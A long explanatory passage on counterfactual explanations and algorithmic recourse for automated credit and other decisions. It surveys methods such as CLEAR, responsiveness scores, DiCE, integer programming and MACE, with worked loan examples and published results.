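The smallest set of variables isn't always the most useful. If a system warns a man that he is at high risk of a heart attack, "because you are male" may be a complete explanation, but he can't act on it. The search can therefore include a penalty for changing each variable, and an infinite penalty excludes a variable.

### Regressions fitted to counterfactuals

White and d'Avila Garcez think a counterfactual on its own explains too little, because it doesn't show how much each variable contributed or how the variables interact. Their system, CLEAR, finds counterfactuals and then fits an equation that should agree with them.

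CLEAR changes one variable at a time until the decision flips. For the loan applicant, it would find that income must rise by 26 or years in the job by 13, and that no change to debt or missed payments alone would flip the decision. It then generates 50,000 artificial cases and keeps about 200 that lie between the applicant and the decision boundary or just beyond it, including cases with each decision. It fits an equation to these cases. The equation can include squared terms and interactions, and must give the right answer for the applicant. CLEAR then uses the equation to predict the value at which each variable would flip the decision, and compares this with the value it found in the first step.

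In one example, a model gave a patient a 69% probability of diabetes. According to CLEAR's equation, the model would have changed its classification if her glucose had been lower by 0.512. The real figure was 0.557, so the equation was off by 0.045. (These numbers are on the model's internal scale, so a doctor would have to convert them before discussing them with her.)

White and d'Avila Garcez tested CLEAR and LIME on 100 cases from each of five datasets and repeated the tests 20 times. They counted a prediction as faithful if it came within 0.25 of the real flip:

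| Dataset | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR with the flips added to its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris (flowers) | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit card default | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 14% | 54% | 81% |

The middle column is the fairer test of CLEAR, because in the last column the equation was fitted using the answers that the test checks. LIME's low figures show that its coefficients are a poor basis for working out "what if" answers, which it wasn't built to provide. CLEAR's results on credit data are not reassuring, since it missed the real flip by too much in 61% of cases, or 45% with the flips added.

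Ordinary measures of fit would not have revealed this. In one test on the Adult data, the equation fit the artificial cases almost perfectly, with an adjusted R² of 0.97, but only 59% of its predicted flips were faithful. CLEAR at least reports the error, so a bank could withhold an explanation that fails the check.

### Responsiveness scores

If the purpose is recourse, a bank could choose variables that the person can change to get the wanted decision. Cheon and colleagues define a variable's responsiveness score as the share of the changes a person could make to it that would produce that decision. To compute this score, a program lists the values the person could reach, or takes a random sample of them, and runs the model on each. The program doesn't need access to the model's weights.

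Suppose the loan applicant's income could take any whole value from 31 to 60. The 5 values from 56 to 60 lead to approval, so income scores 5/30, or about 17%. Debt scores 0 because no level from 0 to 11 leads to approval. The missed payment, which SHAP ranked first, also scores 0. The letter should therefore mention income and leave out debt and the missed payment. Changing those two together would also lead to approval, but the scores don't reflect this because they are calculated by changing one variable at a time.

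The score also depends on the variable's range. If income could go up to 100, its score would be 45/70, or 64%, although raising it by £26,000 would be no easier. If instead years in the job could take any value from 3 to 20, that variable would score 6/18, or 33%, and come ahead of income in the letter, even though she would have to wait 13 years. Cheon and colleagues suggest weighting changes by how hard they are to make, but someone then has to supply those weights.

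They tested the scores on three public credit datasets, with the variables cut into ranges so that a program could try every possibility. Each explanation listed up to four variables. These are the results for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

| Dataset | Refused people whom a change to one variable could help | LIME lists with no responsive variable | SHAP lists with no responsive variable | SHAP lists with none, after dropping unchangeable variables |
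|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 41.0% | 92.7% | 77.3% | 70.3% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 91.7% | 100% | 65.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 65.5% | 46.8% | 33.1% |

The HELOC figures overstate SHAP's shortcomings, because no change to a single variable could help 59% of the people refused, so no method could have listed a responsive variable for them. Some needed to change several variables together, and 22.2% had fixed predictions, which no action open to them could change. The German data are stronger evidence against SHAP, which listed no responsive variable for anyone, although nearly three-quarters could have succeeded by changing one. Dropping the unchangeable variables helped in all three datasets, but many lists still contained no variable that worked.

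Lists chosen by responsiveness score contained only responsive variables, but only because the method selects for responsiveness. The method also gives no list to people whom no single change can help. They would need another kind of explanation, particularly in Europe, where the right to an explanation doesn't depend on whether the person can change the result.

Naming a responsive variable can still mislead an applicant if the letter doesn't say how far to change it, or in which direction. One applicant, scored by a more complex model, was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her if she had used less than 50.4%, or between 65.1% and 67.7%, so cutting her use to 66% would have got her the loan, but cutting it further to 55% would not. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only change in income that would have secured the loan was a drop of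 at least 581. A counterfactual would give both applicants a definite target, though telling the second to earn less would be absurd advice.

### Hidden value judgements

Barocas and colleagues argue that naming some variables and omitting others always involves judgements about what is good for the person, and that automation makes these judgements easy to overlook. Their argument applies to both counterfactuals and reasons notices.

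To decide which variable is easiest to change, a program needs to measure changes in all of them on a common scale. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income, and another's with $10,000, so the same applicant could receive a different explanation from each. Neither figure measures how hard it would be for her to earn more. A lender also doesn't know what else she wants, so it might tell her to stay in her job when she is planning to leave for better health insurance. Leaving a variable out can also do harm, because an applicant who hears only about income and debt may change jobs without realising that her years in the job count.

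A lender can also choose which changes to describe to suit its own interests. The changes that would qualify an applicant for a high-interest loan may differ from those that would qualify her for a low-interest one. A lender that describes only the changes needed for the high-interest loan serves its own profit without saying anything false. To give her better advice, it would have to learn about her health, family and plans, which would reduce her privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox.

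One response is to let the applicant choose among several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues proposed. Other researchers have suggested tools that let applicants try out changes or tell the lender which changes they can't or won't make. Barocas and colleagues think these may be the most promising approaches, but warn that answering enough queries would reveal the model. An applicant who could see scores could work out the loan model's four weights and constant with only five well-chosen queries.

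They also suggest that the law should at least require lenders to disclose how they choose the variables, and that it might oblige lenders to act in the applicant's interest, as a lawyer must for a client. Disclosure seems easier to achieve. Lenders would still have to judge which variables to use, but an applicant who knew that her bank's program never considers job changes could ask about them.

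Cheon and colleagues avoid some of the judgements by using only constraints that nobody would dispute, such as that people don't get younger. The resulting list of changes may include waiting 13 years. A more useful list needs assumptions about the applicant's life, and Barocas and colleagues want lenders to disclose those assumptions.

### Variables the bank has not collected

None of these methods can use a variable the model never received. If the bank accepts guarantors but didn't ask the applicant whether she had one, no explanation of the refusal will include finding one.

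Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, consider a person who applies with only basic information and could supply more by giving up some time or privacy. Their program first estimates the outcome's Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, leaves no other variable useful for predicting the outcome. It then chooses which variable from this set to request next, giving priority to those that might open up the most new options relative to the time or privacy given up.

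On HELOC, the program required values for an average of 4 of the 22 variables, compared with about 18 for three existing methods. On the German credit data, it required 2 of 20, compared with 15 or 16. Most of this reduction comes from the design, because the program is restricted to variables in the blanket, which contained 5 variables for HELOC and 2 for the German data. Galwaduge and Samarabandu also assigned the costs themselves and assumed that people could change any variable in the blanket that wasn't sensitive. The experiments therefore show that a bank might be able to suggest changes after asking fewer questions, but they don't show that applicants could make those changes.

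### Building the model on few variables

Barocas and colleagues note that businesses like such explanations because they don't limit the model's complexity. The alternative is to limit the model itself. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, did this on 17 March 2026 by replacing a score based on about 250 data attributes with one based on 12 criteria, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Each criterion earns points, and the total ranges from 100 to 999, according to SCHUFA.

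A person with no recorded payment problems gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has settled a problem gets 100 points straight away, 135 after a year and 152 after two years. A person who settled a debt two years ago can work out her own counterfactual by subtraction, without LIME, SHAP or a search program. She has 112 points fewer than she would have had without the problem. She would still need the lender's threshold to know whether those points would have got her the contract.

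People still complain about the score, although it now uses fewer variables. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) collected cases from its members' advice centres between March and May 2026 for *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). Some people couldn't find out why their score had fallen or how to raise it. Others understood the criteria but objected to losing points for moving house or switching to a cheaper bank account. One man asked what his flat had to do with his finances. These selected cases don't show how common such problems are, but they do show that people can recognise a variable and still see no good reason for using it.

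Some of the criteria are also hard to act on. The age of a person's oldest credit card increases only with time, and consumers told advisers they couldn't control how often companies made enquiries about them. According to Biallo, SCHUFA says age is not one of the criteria. But a 22-year-old complained to an advice centre that his short history of contracts and addresses counted against him, and few people his age could have a long one.

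According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, only about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores use the new one so far. SCHUFA expects about 50% of all its corporate customers to use it by the end of 2026. Until a company switches, a person it refuses may look up a clear score that played no part in the decision, as may have happened to CK in Austria.

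## Defining the smallest acceptable change

After a bank decides which variables an explanation may mention, its program still has to choose among the many changes that would have led to approval. Most programs report the smallest change. Which change counts as smallest depends on how the program puts income, debt and years in a job on a common scale.

### The 2017 objective

Wachter and colleagues wrote the task as a formula for a computer to minimise:

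min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's recorded inputs, x′ is an altered version of them, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered version, and y′ is the score she needs. The squared term, multiplied by λ, is a penalty for missing that score, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two sets of inputs. Because the formula takes the maximum over λ, the penalty for even a tiny miss can grow without limit, so only an x′ that reaches the target score can be the solution. In practice, the program starts with a modest λ, finds the best x′, then raises λ and repeats the search until the score is close enough.

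Suppose the program may change only the loan applicant's income, and counts every £8,000 as one unit of distance. These are its answers as λ rises:

| λ | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | −1.25 |
| 10 | 53.5 | −0.125 |
| 100 | 55.75 | −0.0125 |
| 1,000 | 55.975 | −0.00125 |

The income gets ever closer to 56 without reaching it, so the bank would refuse the applicant in every row. A programmer can get round this by aiming slightly above the threshold. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, notes that a very large λ also creates a deep, narrow valley in the formula's values along the decision boundary, which search programs handle badly. Russell, one of the formula's three authors, therefore drops λ and minimises the distance under the strict condition that the model gives the wanted decision.

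The squared penalty can also lead to larger changes than approval requires. If a model returns a probability of approval and the target is 1, the program keeps trying to raise the applicant's probability towards 1 even after it has passed 0.5. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, replace the squared penalty with max(0, 1 − z), where z is the model's raw output before it is converted to a probability. This penalty is zero once z reaches 1, a probability of about 0.73, so their method favours some margin above 0.5 but not certainty.

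### Measuring the distance

Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes after dividing each one by the variable's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

To find the MAD of income, the program takes the median income, works out how far each person's income is from it, and takes the median of those gaps. If five people earn 22, 30, 38, 46 and 90, the median is 38, the gaps are 16, 8, 0, 8 and 52, and the MAD is 8. The standard deviation of the same incomes is about 24, mostly because of the person earning 90.

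Without this scaling, the answer depends on the units. If the bank recorded debt in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, paying off £5,000 would count as a change of 5,000, while staying in the job five more years would count as a change of 5, even though each adds 0.5 to the score.

The formula can also add up absolute changes instead of squared ones. Changing one variable by 2 units and changing two variables by 1 unit each both give an absolute distance of 2. The squared distance is 4 for the single change and 2 for the pair, so minimising it favours spreading the change across variables. Under absolute distance, each further unit of change in a variable adds the same amount to the distance, so the program can put the whole change into whichever variable raises the score most per unit. It turns to another variable only when the first can change no further, so the explanation is usually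 short.

### The law-school experiment

Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on their small network for law students. It predicts a first-year grade from a student's earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, which the data record as 0 for white and 1 for black. They asked what would have given each student an exactly average prediction. Each cell below lists race, grade average and exam score:

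| Student's record | Squared, unscaled, race free to vary | Squared, unscaled, race 0 or 1 | Absolute, divided by MAD, race 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, 3.1, 39.0 | 0.3, 3.0, 39.0 | White, 1.5, 38.4 | White, 3.1, 34.0 |
| White, 3.7, 48.0 | 0.9, 3.5, 47.9 | White, −1.6, 45.9 | White, 3.7, 32.4 |
| Black, 3.3, 28.0 | −0.3, 3.5, 28.1 | White, 5.3, 28.9 | White, 3.3, 33.5 |
| Black, 2.4, 28.5 | −0.4, 2.6, 28.6 | White, 4.8, 29.4 | White, 2.4, 35.8 |
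| White, 2.7, 18.3 | −1.0, 2.9, 18.4 | White, 8.4, 20.6 | White, 2.7, 34.9 |

When race could take any value, the program assigned students meaningless values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result. This gave valid race values but impossible grades, including 8.4 and −1.6 on a scale that normally stops at about 4. The distance measure was unscaled, so it counted a change of one grade point the same as a change of one exam point, although exam scores vary far more.

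Dividing by the standard deviation brought every grade average back to between 2.6 and 3.5, though the squared distance still altered all five slightly. Using absolute distance and the MAD left the grade averages unchanged and altered the exam score instead.

The repaired results also show that race affects this network's predictions, which the fractional results had obscured. Both black students' explanations include becoming white, and no white student's explanation includes becoming black. Wachter and colleagues expected this because they chose a dataset known to produce biased models. The table covers only five students, and the explanations don't show how much race matters because the exam score changes at the same time.

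### The loan applicant's smallest change

For the invented bank, suppose the MAD is 8 for income, 3 for years in the job and 4 for debt. Missed payments are a problem. If most applicants have none, the median is 0, most gaps are 0 and the MAD is 0, so the formula would divide by zero. Russell points out that this always happens with yes-or-no variables, and he substitutes the standard deviation, rescaled to be comparable with a MAD. Suppose for now that the bank's substitute is 1:

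| Variable | Scale | Score gained per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.8 |
| Income | 8 | 0.4 |
| Debt | 4 | 0.4 |
| Years in job | 3 | 0.3 |

The applicant needs 1.3 more points. Under absolute distance, the program first removes the missed payment, which gains 0.8 points for a distance of 1. No missed payments remain, so the other 0.5 points must come from income or debt, at a distance of 1.25. The total distance is 2.25 whether the program lowers the debt to £7,000, raises the income to £40,000, or combines smaller changes to both, such as an income of £35,000 and a debt of £9,500.

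Minimising squared distance changes all four variables, giving an income of £33,960, 3.11 years in the job, a debt of £10,020 and 0.01 missed payments. No change is large, but 0.01 missed payments is impossible, and rounding it to 0 would still leave the applicant with four changes to read about.

The substitute scale, introduced to avoid division by zero, can determine whether an applicant is told about her missed payment. If the scale were below 0.5, removing the missed payment would count as a change of more than 2, and the program would instead suggest raising income to £56,000. The scale could easily be that low. If one applicant in five had missed a single payment and the rest none, the standard deviation would be 0.4 and the rescaled figure about 0.27.

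If the payment really was late, she can't undo it. The smallest distance then rises to 3.25, for either an income of £56,000 or an income of £40,000 combined with a debt of £4,000.

There are many other distances. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists more than half a dozen and notes that the choice significantly affects the results. The simplest counts how many variables change, so changing only income to £56,000 would tie at 1 with changing only time in the job to 15 years. *DiCoFlex* (2025) describes a system in which users can adjust the power p in the distance (1 for absolute changes, 2 for squared ones) to choose how strongly to favour few changes. The setting encourages small changes in the remaining variables but doesn't freeze them. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) measures how far a change moves the person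 up or down the ranking of everyone in the data. That measure doesn't depend on units either, and it reflects that an extra £10,000 moves someone on £30,000 past far more people than someone on £200,000.

### Ruling out impossible changes

Distance doesn't distinguish possible changes from impossible ones, so programmers add constraints, many of which are simple limits. For their diabetes model, Wachter and colleagues kept every variable within the range found in the training data. Mothilal and colleagues let users set their own limits, such as a maximum income, or list the variables that may change. Other constraints restrict the direction of change. For the loan applicant, a program might require that years in the job not fall below 2, that debt not fall below 0 and that missed payments stay at 1.

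Categories need more care. Exactly one home-ownership column must equal 1 throughout the search, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) includes this rule as a constraint. Russell deals with a harder case from American credit data. One variable holds the number of months since a person's last serious late payment, but it can also hold −7, −8 or −9, which are codes for situations such as having no credit record. Moving from −7 to −8 is therefore a change of situation, even though it is numerically as small as moving from 7 months to 8.

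Russell splits such a variable into one column for the number and a yes-or-no column for each code. His constraints allow either the number or one code to be active, and the number can change only when it is active. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) reports that Russell's software treated the first category of a purely categorical variable as a continuous number. This seemed to cause no trouble with logistic regression, but on some neural networks it produced values that were neither 0 nor 1.

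Categories also have no natural distance. Mothilal and colleagues count any switch between categories as a distance of 1. They considered basing the distance on how common each category is, but decided that this doesn't reflect effort, since a degree is hard to get however many people have one. Their rule has a similar weakness, because it counts getting a degree the same as any other switch.

Constraints can leave no solution. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) proves that if a linear model gives nonzero weight to a variable that people can raise and lower without limit, everyone can get approved. If the other variables are limited, a single unchangeable one can make approval impossible. Suppose a model gives one point for each of three yes-or-no achievements, takes off 1.5 points for a fact the person can't change, and requires 3 points. Anyone with that fact can reach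 at most 1.5. If the loan applicant couldn't earn more than £31,000 or wait for her next work anniversary, clearing her debt would bring her score only to −0.05, and her refusal would be a fixed prediction, meaning that no change open to her could reverse it.

### Offering several options

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several explanations, and suggest finding them by starting the search from different random points and keeping the different results. Russell notes that this doesn't work for a linear model, because its formula has no separate local minima where the searches could end.

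Russell's alternative is to find one explanation, forbid the changes it used, and search again. If a ban leaves no solution, the program lifts it. On the loan model, with the missed payment held fixed, the first explanation might be an income of £56,000. With income barred, the program would suggest clearing the debt and staying in the job for one more year, at a distance of 3.33. With debt barred too, the only remaining option is 15 years in the job. The applicant gets three quite different options, though the last is not much use to her.

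Mothilal and colleagues search for all the options together, with a program called DiCE that other researchers still build on, as in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026). For k options c₁ to cₖ, DiCE minimises:

average penalty + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × det(K)

The last term rewards variety. K is a table with a row and a column for each option, and the entry for options i and j is 1/(1 + distance between them). The diagonal entries are 1 because each option is at distance 0 from itself. For two options with off-diagonal entry s, the determinant, det(K), is 1 − s². It is 0 when the options are identical (s = 1) and approaches 1 as the options get farther apart and s shrinks. With more options, the determinant is still 0 if any two are the same.

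DiCE averages the scaled changes over the variables instead of adding them up. Pairing an income of £56,000 with various alternatives then gives:

| Second option | Distance between the two | s | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 57 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Income 40, debt 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Debt 0, years in job 3 | 1.65 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Income 200 | 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.97 |

An income of £57,000 adds almost nothing, as it should. Clearing the debt and waiting a year scores better than changing both income and debt, and is only slightly further from the applicant's record. DiCE would therefore select it unless λ₁ were more than about ten times λ₂.

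The bottom row shows a weakness in scoring variety, because an income of £200,000 scores highest although it gives her no new kind of option. Only the distance term excludes it, and someone has to decide how to weight the two terms. Mothilal and colleagues recognise that rewarding variety can encourage big changes. They leave sparsity out of the formula because the number of changed variables is awkward to minimise. Instead, they remove unnecessary changes afterwards.

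### Whose costs count

All these distances are proxies for effort, and the MAD is a poor one. It counts income as easy to change when applicants' incomes differ widely. But incomes differ mainly because people have different jobs, which doesn't make it easier for any one applicant to earn more.

*Follow the Herd* (2026) proposes learning the cost from data on what people in a given situation tend to do next. The cost of moving from one state to another is proportional to −log p, where p is the probability that a person makes that move. If one person in ten in the applicant's position went on to earn £56,000, the cost would be 2.3, and if one in a hundred did, it would be 4.6. Unlike the MAD, this takes her starting point into account. But a change may be rare because few people like her had the chance to make it, and the method would still assign it a high cost if she already had a job offer.

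Most methods also apply one cost function to everyone and never revise it. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) criticises both practices. If people are repeatedly advised to get another qualification but change jobs instead, the function probably assigns too low a cost to education and too high a cost to changing jobs. A program could use their behaviour to correct it.

A more direct method is to ask the applicant. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of answer. A hard constraint rules out a variable for this person, even if most people could change it. A soft constraint reflects how difficult she would find the change, and the formula uses it to weight changes to that variable. Before the program searches for changes, applicants can sort variables into possible and impossible to change, and can also rank them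 or score their difficulty.

Suppose the loan applicant ranks paying off debt as easiest, waiting in her job as next and earning more as hardest, and the bank gives these weights of 1, 4 and 7. Raising her income to £56,000 then scores 22.75, while clearing the debt and waiting a year scores 4.33, so she is advised to do the second because its score is lower. An applicant with an identical record and the opposite ranking would still be advised to earn £56,000. Budde and colleagues include a setting that allows uneven spacing between the weights, which could turn 1, 4 and 7 into 1, 2.5 and 7.

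They tested what happens when people can change fewer variables, using artificial loan data with four variables that are changeable in principle. One method searched a grid of possible actions and accepted only plausible results. The other was a neural network that they had trained to produce advice quickly, and it treated plausibility as a preference. Both allowed for the effects of one variable on another:

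| Variables each person could change | Grid search: people with working advice | Network: people with working advice | Network: people with plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With two usable variables, the grid search found no recommendation for nearly half of the people. The network found one for almost everyone, but more than half of its results were less typical of the data than the person's original record. The average size of the recommended changes rose only a little, but that average covers only valid recommendations and leaves out the people who got none.

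Soft constraints left fewer people without advice. When people ranked all four variables by difficulty but ruled none out, the grid search still found advice for 95.9% of them. But between 39% and 49% of people were told to change the variable they had ranked hardest, compared with 61% when the program didn't use rankings. People who can't change a variable therefore need a way to rule it out, because ranking it hardest doesn't reliably exclude it from the advice.

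Budde and colleagues drew all these preferences at random, so neither their figures nor their fairness test shows what real applicants would rule out. For the fairness test, they invented a race variable that affected only which variables people could change. This design made a gap in average costs between the groups likely, and they found one. The test does establish that a reviewer who uses one cost function for everybody could miss such a gap completely.

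### Properties that cannot hold together

Researchers have proposed many properties that a good explanation should have, and it would be convenient to demand them all. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that this is impossible. They treat an explanation as a set of input values and define nine properties of the method that produces it:

| Property | What it requires |
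|---|---|
| Success | Everyone gets at least one explanation |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | People with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | The explanation uses only values the person has now |
| Coreness | It uses only values shared by everyone with that decision |
| Sceptical validity | If all those values change, so does the decision, whatever the new values are |
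| Novelty | The explanation uses only values the person doesn't have |
| Weak validity | Putting those values into this person's record changes the decision |
| Strong validity | Nobody with those values gets the original decision |

They identify seven combinations of properties that no method can satisfy for every model and every person. One is Success, Novelty and Strong validity. An income of £40,000 and no missed payments would get the loan applicant approved, but only because of her other inputs. Someone with the same income and payment record but a debt of £20,000 could be refused. An income of £40,000, a debt of £10,000 and no missed payments would guarantee approval for anybody, since even a person who started work today would score 0.

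Suppose an applicant has no missed payments and is refused because of a low income. Novelty prevents her explanation from mentioning missed payments, because she already has none, so the guarantee would have to cover people with any number of missed payments. If the bank's records allow up to 12 missed payments, incomes up to 100 and up to 40 years in a job, the best possible score with 12 missed payments is −1.6, and no guarantee exists. The bank could leave her without an explanation, let the guarantee repeat facts that are already true of her, or settle for a statement that holds only for her.

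Methods that minimise a distance all do the last of these. Amgoud and Cooper prove that such methods satisfy Success, Novelty and Weak validity, whatever distance they use. Changing the distance therefore changes which explanation a person gets, but never turns it into a rule that also applies to other people.

Success, Non-triviality, Novelty and Equivalence also conflict. A bank can't send every refused applicant the same list of changes, because some will already have the values it lists.

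Amgoud and Cooper think people may prefer a different form of explanation, which satisfies Feasibility and Sceptical validity. It picks out part of the person's current record and states that the decision would have been different without it. In their example model, a friend goes to the beach whenever the weather is hot, so "because it is hot" covers every alternative temperature. Such explanations are short, but they don't always exist. With a scoring model like the invented bank's, there is none for the refused applicant, because each of her four inputs could have been worse as well as better, and worse values would still have led to a refusal.

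Limiting explanations to changes a person can make may also violate Success, as it did for many of the people in Budde and colleagues' tests. Even where a smallest change exists, it can be hard to recognise. A program can check that a change works by running the model once, but checking that no smaller change works is co-NP-complete when the model is an arbitrary logical formula. This means that no known method stays fast in every case as the number of variables grows.

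## Algorithms that search for the change

Proving that no smaller change would work can take impractically long on a complicated model, so every search algorithm makes a trade-off. Some work only on simple models, some are slow, and most can't guarantee that the change they find is the smallest. The choice of algorithm also depends on how much of the system the user can see. The bank has its model's weights and the records of past applicants, while an adviser helping the refused applicant may have only a web form that returns a decision for the figures she enters.

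Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *Recourse Bench*, sort 27 methods into six families according to how they search. Sorting by access and guarantee gives a slightly longer list:

| Family | Access needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | The model's slopes | None |
| Integer programming | Every weight of a linear model | The cheapest permitted change, or proof that none works |
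| Logical solvers | The whole model, as a program | A change within a chosen margin of the smallest |
| Tree methods | Every split in every tree | The smallest change, but only from an exact search |
| Query-only search | Decisions on altered inputs | None |
| Latent-space search | Past records, plus slopes or decisions | None, though answers tend to resemble the records |
| Paths through real cases | Past records and the model's output for each | The answer is a real case |
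| Trained generators | Past records, plus slopes during training | None for any single answer |

### Gradient descent

Wachter and colleagues' method starts from the applicant's record and repeatedly changes it slightly, in the direction that lowers the value of their formula fastest. The program gets this direction from the gradient, which lists how fast that value changes as each input increases.

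Suppose λ is 10 and only the loan applicant's income can change. At £30,000, the penalty falls at a rate of 1.3 per extra £1,000 and the distance rises by 0.125, so the program raises her income. If each step, in thousands of pounds, is 10 times the net slope, her income goes from £30,000 to £41,750, then to about £47,600 and £50,600. It settles at £53,500, where a further rise would add as much to the distance as it took off the penalty. The program then increases λ and continues the search.

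Gradient descent is quick even for very large networks, because the software that trains them already computes gradients. Its answers are less dependable, because with a neural network the formula's value can have many dips, and the program may stop in one that isn't the deepest. It can therefore fail to find a change even when one exists. Gradient descent also can't deal directly with decision trees, because their output changes only in jumps and the slope is zero almost everywhere. Another limitation is that it moves through fractional values, which make no sense for a count such as missed payments.

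### Integer programming for linear models

A linear model allows much more certainty. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu list the permitted changes to each variable and score each change by difficulty. They then pass the list to an integer-programming solver, which is standard software for choosing among whole-number options.

For the loan applicant, suppose missed payments and years in the job are fixed, her income can rise by at most £20,000, and her debt can't fall below 0. Let a be the rise in income and b the fall in debt, both in whole thousands of pounds. With the same scales as before (8 for income and 4 for debt), the integer programme is:

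- minimise a/8 + b/4
- subject to 0.05a + 0.1b ≥ 1.3
- with a in {0, 1, …, 20} and b in {0, 1, …, 12}

A solver typically begins by ignoring the whole-number rule, which gives a lower limit on the cost, here 3.25. Any whole-number answer with a cost of 3.25 must be optimal. If there were none, the solver would split the problem in two, for example into income rises of up to £9,000 and rises of £10,000 or more, and find a limit for each part. It can discard any part whose limit exceeds the cost of an answer it has already found.

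There are 273 combinations of a and b, and 100 of them would get the applicant approved. Ten tie at the lowest cost:

| Extra income (£000) | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt paid off (£000) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

The solver returns one of these, and which one depends on arbitrary details, such as the order in which it tries the options. As a result, the applicant could be asked to do very different things. She might read that she needs to earn £50,000, or that £32,000 would be enough if she cleared her debt.

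The tie arises because income and debt happen to add the same score per unit of cost. A slightly different scale would break the tie, but not in a more sensible way. If the scale for debt were 4.1, the solver would return clearing the debt and raising income by £2,000, and if it were 3.9, the full £20,000 rise. The adjustment would change what applicants are told, though nobody at the bank would think of it as a decision about that.

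Ustun, Spangher and Liu produce several options, which they call a flipset, by banning the combination of variables changed in the first answer and solving again. This would not reveal the tie, because all ten answers change both income and debt, so the ban removes the other nine along with the first. Changing only one of the two is not enough within these limits. The bank could instead hold the cost at 3.25 and solve again for whatever matters most to the applicant, such as the smallest rise in income.

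In the 2018 experiments on credit data, a commercial solver took less than a tenth of a second to return either the easiest change that would alter the outcome or a proof that none existed. Such a proof can establish that a refusal is a fixed prediction, at least within the limits set on the allowed changes. This guarantee doesn't extend to non-linear models. A program can replace such a model with a linear approximation around the applicant, as LIME does, and search that instead. It may find changes that work, but if it finds none, the cause could be an error in the approximation.

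### Logical solvers

Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019) extended the guarantee to other kinds of model with a program called MACE, described in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*. MACE rewrites the trained model as a logical formula. A decision tree becomes a set of statements such as "if income is below 40 and debt is above 8, refuse". In a common kind of neural network, each unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise, which MACE writes as an either-or statement. MACE then adds the distance limit and any rules, such as keeping age fixed, to the formula, and a solver determines whether any inputs satisfy all of it.

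MACE finds the smallest distance by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it. Suppose the loan applicant's missed payments and years in the job are fixed, and the search starts with distances from 0 to 8. The solver finds an approved set of inputs within 4, none within 2, none within 3, one within 3.5, one within 3.25 and none within 3.125. After these six checks, the smallest distance lies between 3.125 and 3.25. Narrowing the range to a thousandth of its starting width takes 10 checks, and narrowing it to a hundred-thousandth takes only 17.

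A single check can be very slow, however, because each either-or statement may double the number of cases to consider. Twenty of them allow about a million. Karimi and colleagues' neural network had only 20 hidden units, which was tiny even in 2019. These were the average times per person in seconds, for absolute distance at the highest accuracy they tried:

| Model | Adult (income) | Credit card default | COMPAS (bail) |
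|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7 | 25 | 0.7 |
| Decision tree | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| Random forest | 85 | 90 | 20 |
| Neural network | 44,470 | 4,736 | 257 |

According to the paper's text, the search takes up to three hours for the neural network, but the average on the Adult dataset is over twelve hours. In 2026, Ahmed and colleagues still described exponential growth in running time as a common problem with such methods.

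In return, MACE found an answer for all 500 people tested with each model and dataset. Its answers were closer than those of the competing methods by an average of 70% on Adult, 75% on the credit data and 21% on COMPAS. On logistic regression, they were also 5% to 42% closer in absolute distance than the integer programme's, although both methods are presented as exact for linear models. The difference probably arises because an integer programme is exact only for its own list of permitted changes and its own way of weighing them.

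Some of the closest counterfactuals were useless as advice because they changed the person's age. This was true of a fifth of those found for the random forest on the Adult dataset. When Karimi and colleagues held age fixed for those people, the distance to the closest counterfactual doubled on average.

### Searching through trees

The splits in a decision tree divide the possible inputs into boxes, with one decision for each box. For a single tree, a program can calculate the smallest change that would move an input into each box that results in approval, then choose the smallest of those changes. This is harder for a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees.

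Feature Tweak, a method from 2017, tries every route from a tree's first split to a leaf that predicts approval. For each route, it changes the person's values just enough to follow it, then runs the whole forest on the changed values. It keeps the smallest change that switches the forest's output to approval.

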